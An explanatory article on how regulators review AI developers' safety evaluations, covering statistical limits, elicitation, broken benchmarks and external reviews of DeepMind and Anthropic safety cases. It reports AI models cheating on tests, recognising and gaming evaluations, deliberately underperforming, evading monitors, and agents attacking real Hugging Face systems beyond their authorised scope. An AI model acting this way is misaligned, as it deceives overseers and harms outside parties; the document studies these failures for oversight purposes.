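# How regulators review AI developers' safety evaluations: accepting, correcting or returning an assessment

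## What a regulator receives and the decisions open to it

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into a company's network or guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests themselves or pay others to run them, and they rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model and to whom. Governments increasingly want to see the results too. For example, a company that has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers its model's risks.

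A public authority receives an assessment, which consists of the test results and a conclusion that somebody has drawn from them. The authority can accept the assessment, correct it, or return it to the company for another attempt. Its choice determines who does any missing work and whose judgement the public relies on.

### From the test to the regulator's desk

The developer, the company that builds the model and answers for its safety, normally sets the question an evaluation must answer. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the process that follows. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, which are simpler stand-ins for the dangerous acts, and try to get the model to perform these tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer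 concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last step is an assumption that developers leave implicit, and they want regulators to make developers write down such assumptions and justify them to outside experts.

The evaluator is whoever runs the tests. It may be a team inside the developer, an outside firm or nonprofit, or a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An evaluation is commissioned if the developer arranges and pays for it, even when an outside firm runs the tests.

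Outside evaluators work largely on the developer's terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to let it examine the Astra model for five business days before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Evaluators also told NPR that no common standard governs what their reports must include, and the "system card" a developer publishes with a new model can give little detail about how the testers reached their results.

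The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had already argued in *Required Evaluations* (2024) that the law should require independent evaluations, where warranted, as a check on false claims. It acknowledged the objections that standards were scarce and that the cost would fall most heavily on small businesses.

Someone then has to decide what the results mean. An evaluator can report only how many tasks the model solved, or can also judge the risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against the people in charge of it. The reviewers recommend that when a company bases a release on such an argument, it should write the argument itself, because it is responsible for the release.

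A regulator receives a document and rarely the model itself. Unless it has the power to request more information or run tests, it can check only what the developer has written down. *Lessons from External Review* therefore asks developers to submit the full evaluation design and their argument for why the results support the claim. A table of scores alone would not let a reviewer trace the conclusion back to the evidence.

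### What the document contains

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

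Scores like these depend on how hard the testers try. Evaluators call that effort elicitation. It includes the prompts, the tools, any further training and the computing budget they use to bring out a model's full ability. Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the network attack, and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit.

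*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the token budget on seven sets of tasks and found that it varied widely. On FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain differed considerably between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. A reader who does not know the budget therefore cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small budget.

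Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer's case for its safety depends on safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from obtaining harmful information or actions from an AI system. Examples include refusal training and filters that block dangerous answers. A safeguard evaluation tests whether these measures prevent misuse.

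Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out how a developer could run one:

- Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm they are worried about.
- A red team, people with an incentive to get round the protections, tries to make the model fulfil those requests. The developer plots the number each member gets through against the time that member has spent.
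- The developer adjusts these curves for protections it tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a trend.

The output is an estimate of how long someone would have to search for holes before the model became useful to them. The developer still has to work out whether that much effort would deter a real attacker.

A safety case connects test results of either sort to a claim about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. In the paper's example, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per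 year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The example uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because tests show that it stays below certain red lines. The scope includes a margin for expected improvements in the model, and the developer must write a new case once the model outgrows that margin.

An inability argument does not work for a model that has dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a safety case for such models based on safeguards that a red team has attacked. According to the paper, more research is needed to relate the difficulty of breaking the safeguards to the overall risk. Critics in older industries that use safety cases, such as nuclear power and aviation, say they give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little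 empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker receives it. A regulator may be both reviewer and decision-maker.

### An imagined case: 0 of 10

Suppose a developer hires a firm to test whether a model it is about to release could carry out a cyberattack. The model attempts a simulated network attack ten times and never completes it. The firm concludes that the risk is low, and the developer submits the report to the regulator. The regulator then finds that the test gave the model a tenth of the computing budget that customers will have.

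The ten failures are genuine, but they show only that the model did not complete the attack in ten tries on that network with that budget. The failures could also be partly luck. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about one series out of 20. The firm's conclusion is about what customers could do with ten times as much computing, which the firm did not test.

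The model might again score 0 of 10 at the full budget, if more computing does not help it. It might also score about 3 of 10, as Mythos Preview did. Every model in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking exercises was still improving at the cap, which gives a reviewer good reason to worry but does not show what this model would score at the full budget.

### Accepting, correcting and returning

The three-way choice has its model in administrative law, where tribunals review the decisions of government departments. Under section 105 of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the tribunal must affirm a decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it must either make a substitute decision or send the matter back to the decision-maker for reconsideration in accordance with any orders or recommendations it makes. The scheme is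 older than the Act, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal* matches section 105 to a provision in the statute of the tribunal's predecessor.

For an AI regulator, these outcomes reduce to accepting, correcting or returning an assessment. Affirming a decision corresponds to accepting. Varying a decision or substituting a new one corresponds to correcting, since both replace the original finding with the reviewer's. Setting a decision aside and sending it back corresponds to returning. A legislature need not grant all these powers. Some tribunals may only affirm or annul, and must send the case back with directions after annulling.

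A regulator that accepts an assessment allows it to be used as a basis for decisions, with or without conditions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says a review should end in a "reasoned determination of permitted reliance". The reviewer decides what people may use the evidence for, which is narrower than certifying the system permanently. In the imagined case, a regulator could accept the report for a release that limits customers to the tested budget.

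A regulator corrects an assessment by replacing part of it with its own finding. For example, it might replace the conclusion that the risk is low with a statement that the risk at the customers' budget is unknown. If it had access to the model and the resources to test it, it could repeat the test and enter the new figure.

A regulator that returns an assessment sends it back to the developer, with reasons, to redo in whole or in part. The developer would then commission a new series of attempts using the full budget and draw a new conclusion.

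The tribunal analogy fits poorly in one respect in particular. Under section 108 of the Australian Act, a decision that the tribunal has varied or substituted counts for most purposes as the original decision-maker's own. That rule is convenient when the tribunal and the decision-maker are both public bodies, but under the same rule for AI, the developer would be treated as having made a safety finding that it did not make and may dispute. A law that lets regulators correct assessments therefore has to settle who is responsible for the corrected part.

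### Asking, testing and stopping

A regulator may also have powers that are relevant to an assessment but do not decide its outcome, such as the power to demand information. In the imagined case, asking about the token budget would reveal the fault, but the firm's report would remain unchanged until the regulator took a further step.

The regulator may run its own test. New York State is preparing for this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help a state office review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Such testing depends on access, and the UK institute could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic provided the model. The regulator can use the results to correct the developer's figure, or publish them separately without changing the developer's document.

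The power to stop a release is separate from the power to accept or return an assessment. A regulator might accept a thorough and honest assessment that finds a model dangerous, and block the model because of it. It might also return a careless assessment of a model already on sale, but customers would go on using the model while the developer redid the tests unless the regulator could also suspend it. Proposals for regulation often include both kinds of power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes regulators who could require more tests if the existing ones do not show a model to be acceptably safe, which amounts to returning the assessment. They could also act on the model itself by requiring more safeguards or further training, and could in time decide whether to authorise its release.

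Anthropic's draft for a US federal law would reserve halting a model for exceptional cases. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

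At the end of 2026, AI law only partly gives regulators the powers to accept, correct and return assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law lets developers design their own safety practices and has public bodies verify their claims. At the US federal level, *United States* (Tam) finds mostly voluntary safeguards, along with proposals for mandatory ones that Congress has not yet passed.

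## How a developer's evaluation can reach the wrong conclusion

An evaluation can understate danger by leading the developer to think a model is less capable, better behaved or better protected than it is, or it can overstate danger by doing the opposite. Regulators usually worry more about understatement, because the public bears the harm when a dangerous model goes on sale. But overstatement can also deprive customers of a useful model and lead the developer to pay for unnecessary protections.

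### Too few attempts

The figure of 26% in the imagined case is the usual 95% upper limit on the model's true success rate, p. It is the value at which the chance of ten independent failures, (1 − p)^10, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The limit falls slowly as testers add attempts. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it is still near 10% after 30 failures in a row and reaches 1% only after about 300.

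A low success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing every attempt in a test of ten, but an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

A small number of attempts can also exaggerate a change. On the UK institute's network, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval about 7% to 65%) and the newer version in 6 of 10 (about 26% to 88%). Those two counts alone are not enough to show that the newer version was better.

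The formula accounts only for chance variation within one test. If a model makes ten attempts on one simulated network, that network's peculiarities affect all ten. If the network lacks the kind of weakness this model is good at exploiting, a thousand attempts will fail too.

### Weak elicitation

How hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities depends on whether people or the model itself would cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers judging misuse may need more access than the public gets, including a version of the model without safety training and the chance to train it further. For harm that a model might cause on its own, testers have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone can yet show that they have done so.

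Safety training can lead a model to refuse a task it could have completed. If the grader counts the refusal as a failure, the score reflects the safeguard rather than the model's ability. A user who gets around the safeguard could then use an ability that the test didn't record.

The wording of prompts can also make an evaluation understate a model's ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of ordinary use. An earlier benchmark had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every other model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The fixed questions had understated some models' scores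 by up to 0.08, while GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from the change. The testers could not have known in advance which models the fixed questions would suit.

A developer that reuses last year's prompts on this year's model may get a low score mainly because of the prompts, not the model's abilities. A small token budget can also produce a misleadingly low score. Nearly all such errors make the model seem less dangerous than it is. The exception is a test that gives the model hints or tools that no real user would have, which can make it seem more dangerous.

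### Faulty tasks

A test can also grade answers incorrectly. A well-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. For each problem, a model must fix a fault in a real open-source project, and automatic tests hidden from the model check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three expert engineers screen each of 1,699 candidate problems.

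The screening missed a good deal, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem description did not require. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.
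- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to OpenAI's sample, which it deliberately drew from problems that models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. The sample also left out problems that o3 solved reliably, where the engineers would have been most likely to find overly lenient tests.

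Besides strict tests, which understate a model's ability, OpenAI found leaked answers, which overstate it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it already had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks, evidently because the material was in their training data.

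OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. By then, the best model had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

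OpenAI uses coding ability as evidence under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protections, although fixing software is not dangerous in itself. Outsiders can inspect a public benchmark, but they can see a private set of hacking or biology tasks only if the developer shares it.

A task may also work as intended but be the wrong one to test. When a task stands in for a dangerous act, a model's failure at it is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the task before it can carry out the act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting on its own might find a route that requires none of the skills tested.

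### Scoring choices

The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR summarises such results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

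GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

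| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

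METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Its own measurement could not have supported the conclusion.

Whether cheating should count depends on the claim. It should not count towards a claim about useful programming work. But if the question is whether a model could break into computer systems, finding a hole in the test environment is evidence of the relevant skill. A report that gave only 11.3 hours would be accurate under METR's usual rule, but its readers would not learn that another rule produces a figure more than 20 times as high.

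### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested. If it behaves differently as a result, even a very large number of tests that find no problems may provide little evidence of how it behaves outside testing.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will release it only if it never writes insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks the model is equally likely to be aligned (aiming to do the work properly) or misaligned (preferring to write insecure code once in use). If a misaligned model would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, whether in a test or not, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, so a clean record reduces the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1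 in 20,000. But if the misaligned model recognises every test and behaves well in it, it is as certain to pass as an aligned model, and the odds stay even.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. These scores don't measure how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

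Models' written reasoning gives some evidence on the unprompted case. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model over a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that stage. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, although o3 reasoned more about grading and monitoring in general on both kinds of test. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

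Apollo's figures for later OpenAI models go up and down. The trade news site Forkast reports 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at high reasoning effort. Different settings could explain some of this variation, and a lower figure may not be good news.

In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya put o3 under strong pressure to falsify a log. Late in capability training, o3 falsified the log in 95.2% of samples and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well or learned to leave such reasoning out of its written text.

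Models can register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal inside each of six openly available models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The test prompts and the conversations came from different collections, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models they tried this on mentioned evaluation more often, so it is probably not style alone.

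Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In some of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 reasoned a great deal about oversight and misbehaved as often as before. In another, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its release. The share of samples in which it misbehaved, for instance by deliberately answering badly, rose from 1.7% late in capability training to 10.8% in the released version. Li and colleagues add that a model may behave worse in a test because it recognises that a simulation has no real consequences, in which case the result overstates the danger.

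Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often generated statements that it was being tested.

### Test environments that differ from their description

Readers of a report accept its description of the test environment without checking it. They assume, for example, that the network was sealed and that the model had no access to the answers.

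Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, examined the records of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. It found that in 63% of its successes the model had looked up the fix, either in the project's version history or on the web, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This drop is small relative to the share of fixes the model had looked up, so it could evidently solve most of those problems without doing so, but the original score still overstated its ability by 14 percentage points. Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had dropped the benchmark after finding the same kind of copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

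Ordinary configuration mistakes can also produce wrong results. OpenAI revised its model's HealthBench results nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had set up the evaluation wrongly, a mistake that readers could not have detected from a table of scores.

In the worst cases, the test affects systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its system card, OpenAI acknowledges that the incident exposed vulnerabilities in its training and evaluation set-up, and describes stricter controls that followed.

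If a model escapes like this and obtains answers or tools from outside, its score overstates what it could do in the sealed network that the report describes. An honest evaluator may still report that score, believing that the environment was isolated. The escape is also evidence that the model has a dangerous ability and will exceed its instructions. A developer that discards the run as invalid loses that evidence and may understate the danger.

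### Missing results and short testing windows

A report can mislead even when every figure in it is correct, if the developer chose which figures to include. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. If the developer runs five series of ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one has no successes, and the developer could report only that series, as 0 of 10. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team may look harder for faults in runs with alarming results than in runs with comforting ones, and so discard more of the alarming ones.

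The change log of the Astra system card shows that important information can be missing or unclear at launch. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training and how one important test related to that training. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its warning that a model isn't proven reliable just because no failures were observed. Sometimes a whole document is missing, as when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a technical safety report, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*.

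Contracts can limit what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI required review and approval of METR's post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material, and it did not lead METR to change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI also required approval when METR evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed these terms, but if an evaluator does not, readers cannot know that the developer had to approve the text.

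Evaluators also often have little time. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and Apollo Research had about three, according to the software vendor MindStudio. EA Crux Project cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut some testing from weeks or months to a few days. Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of alignment tests before it made Claude Mythos Preview available in its internal tools. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, that round found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only later.

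A short testing window makes other errors more likely. Testers make fewer attempts, put less effort into elicitation and have less time to read logs, so their results tend to understate danger.

### What the document can reveal

A regulator with only the submitted document can detect some of these errors and has no chance with others.

| Error | Usual effect | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
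| Too few attempts | A run of failures understates danger; a lucky success overstates it | In the document, if it gives the number of attempts |
| Weak elicitation | Understates | Budget, prompts and tools can be in the document; only new tests on the model show how much ability the testers missed |
| Faulty tasks | Strict tests understate; lenient tests and leaked answers overstate | In the tasks and the logs; finding leaked answers may require access to the model |
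| Scoring of cheating | Either | In the document, if it gives results under each rule; otherwise in the logs |
| Evaluation awareness | Usually understates | In logs of the model's reasoning, if the model mentions it; otherwise only with access to the model |
| Environment not as described | Either | In logs and configuration files |
| Missing results | Usually understates | In the developer's full record of tests, seldom in the document |
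| Short testing window | Understates | In the document, if it gives the dates |

Even a review of the logs can miss deliberate underperformance. The Astra system card describes tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra could then deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests. Even so, a reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's written reasoning cannot rule out underperformance.

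### The case for trusting developers

Developers can reply that nobody is better placed to test a model. They know how they trained it, can read its raw reasoning, and employ many of the people who understand it best. OpenAI first noticed the leaked SWE-bench Verified answers in its own models. An outside firm with a few days of access would have had trouble noticing them.

Developers also publish findings that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's two audits discredited benchmarks it had promoted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. METR considered it reassuring that OpenAI had detected bad behaviour in Sol and shared details of internal incidents.

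These disclosures deserve some weight, but some deserve more than others. The 48% figure appeared in the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0% on the same test, so the old model's embarrassing result helped to sell the new one. OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor is better evidence of candour, because it concerns the product the company was launching. A regulator can't learn from either disclosure how often developers withhold unfavourable findings, and a developer that is paying for the test has a reason to withhold them.

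Expertise also helps less with errors that the developer cannot see. METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring partly because it was so overt. METR expects it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether they have, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

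## How reviewers check an assessment

Reviewers can find many faults without deep access to a developer's internal systems, but no common standard sets out how they should look. The reviews that outside groups have completed so far, together with the errors a reviewer has to catch, suggest seven steps:

1. Check that the document is complete. It should give the number of attempts, the token budget, the prompts and tools, the scoring rules, the dates, and any runs the testers discarded. The reviewer needs only the document and a list of what it should contain.
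2. Restate the claim and its scope precisely: which model, with which tools, in whose hands, for how long, and which harms. If the document is vague, the reviewer has to be able to question the developer.
3. List the assumptions on which the conclusion rests. A specialist can find many of them by reading, but checking whether they are true takes internal records and conversations with staff.
4. Reanalyse the raw logs, which record what the model did in each attempt. The reviewer needs the tasks and the grading software as well as the logs.
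5. Repeat a sample of the tests. This requires the model itself, enough computing power and, if the claim is about ability, a version without safeguards.
6. Build the strongest case against the conclusion. The reviewer has to know how people will use the model and what controls surround it.
7. Grade each fault by whether it could change the conclusion. This takes judgement but no further access.

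In the imagined case of the model that scored 0 of 10 on a simulated network attack, a reviewer checking the report for completeness would find that it gave no token budget. When restating the claim, the reviewer would see that it concerns the larger budget customers have. If the logs showed that the model was still making progress when its tokens ran out, the reviewer would want a few more attempts at that larger budget. The reviewer would give the fault the highest grade, because success in those attempts would overturn the conclusion that the risk is low.

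### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by people who had little more than the published document. DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, it follows that the model could not cause severe harm through misalignment, so the strength of the argument depends on the premises.

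Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not adopt one another's views. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of safety case writers to look for confirmation.

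The reviewers' most basic objection was that DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Another DeepMind paper leaves society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers could not assess a claim about an undefined harm, so they chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The scope was also unclear. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. A model with access to those products would have many more ways to cause harm. DeepMind also expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but the reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to increase situational awareness because it makes models more useful.

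The reviewers found little support for the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as they are. The case said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples:

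- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both that loss and the CrowdStrike failure were also accidents, so they do not show how often deliberate sabotage would succeed. But the CrowdStrike update shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause severe harm without any stealth, and a model could make such a change on purpose.

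The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had no access to logs, internal engineering documents or the full system. They therefore could not reanalyse the results, and some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published version. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they applied the stricter standard that a release decision would require. The review found gaps in the argument but did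 not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

Many of the objections were apparent on the first reading. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had far more material when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The company wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for requirements that its own safety policy might later impose. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine routes to such a catastrophe, including planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of later models.

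METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material Anthropic supplied: the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and in calls.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might learn to act on a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without writing out its reasoning, because that reasoning can be simple. It considered this unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, given the model's limited abilities.

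Anthropic first said that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

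The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible, though it has stronger objections. METR suspected that the model could recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial. It also cited its own time-horizon tests, in which it had found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had used different software and detection methods for the two models. Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the alignment assessment.

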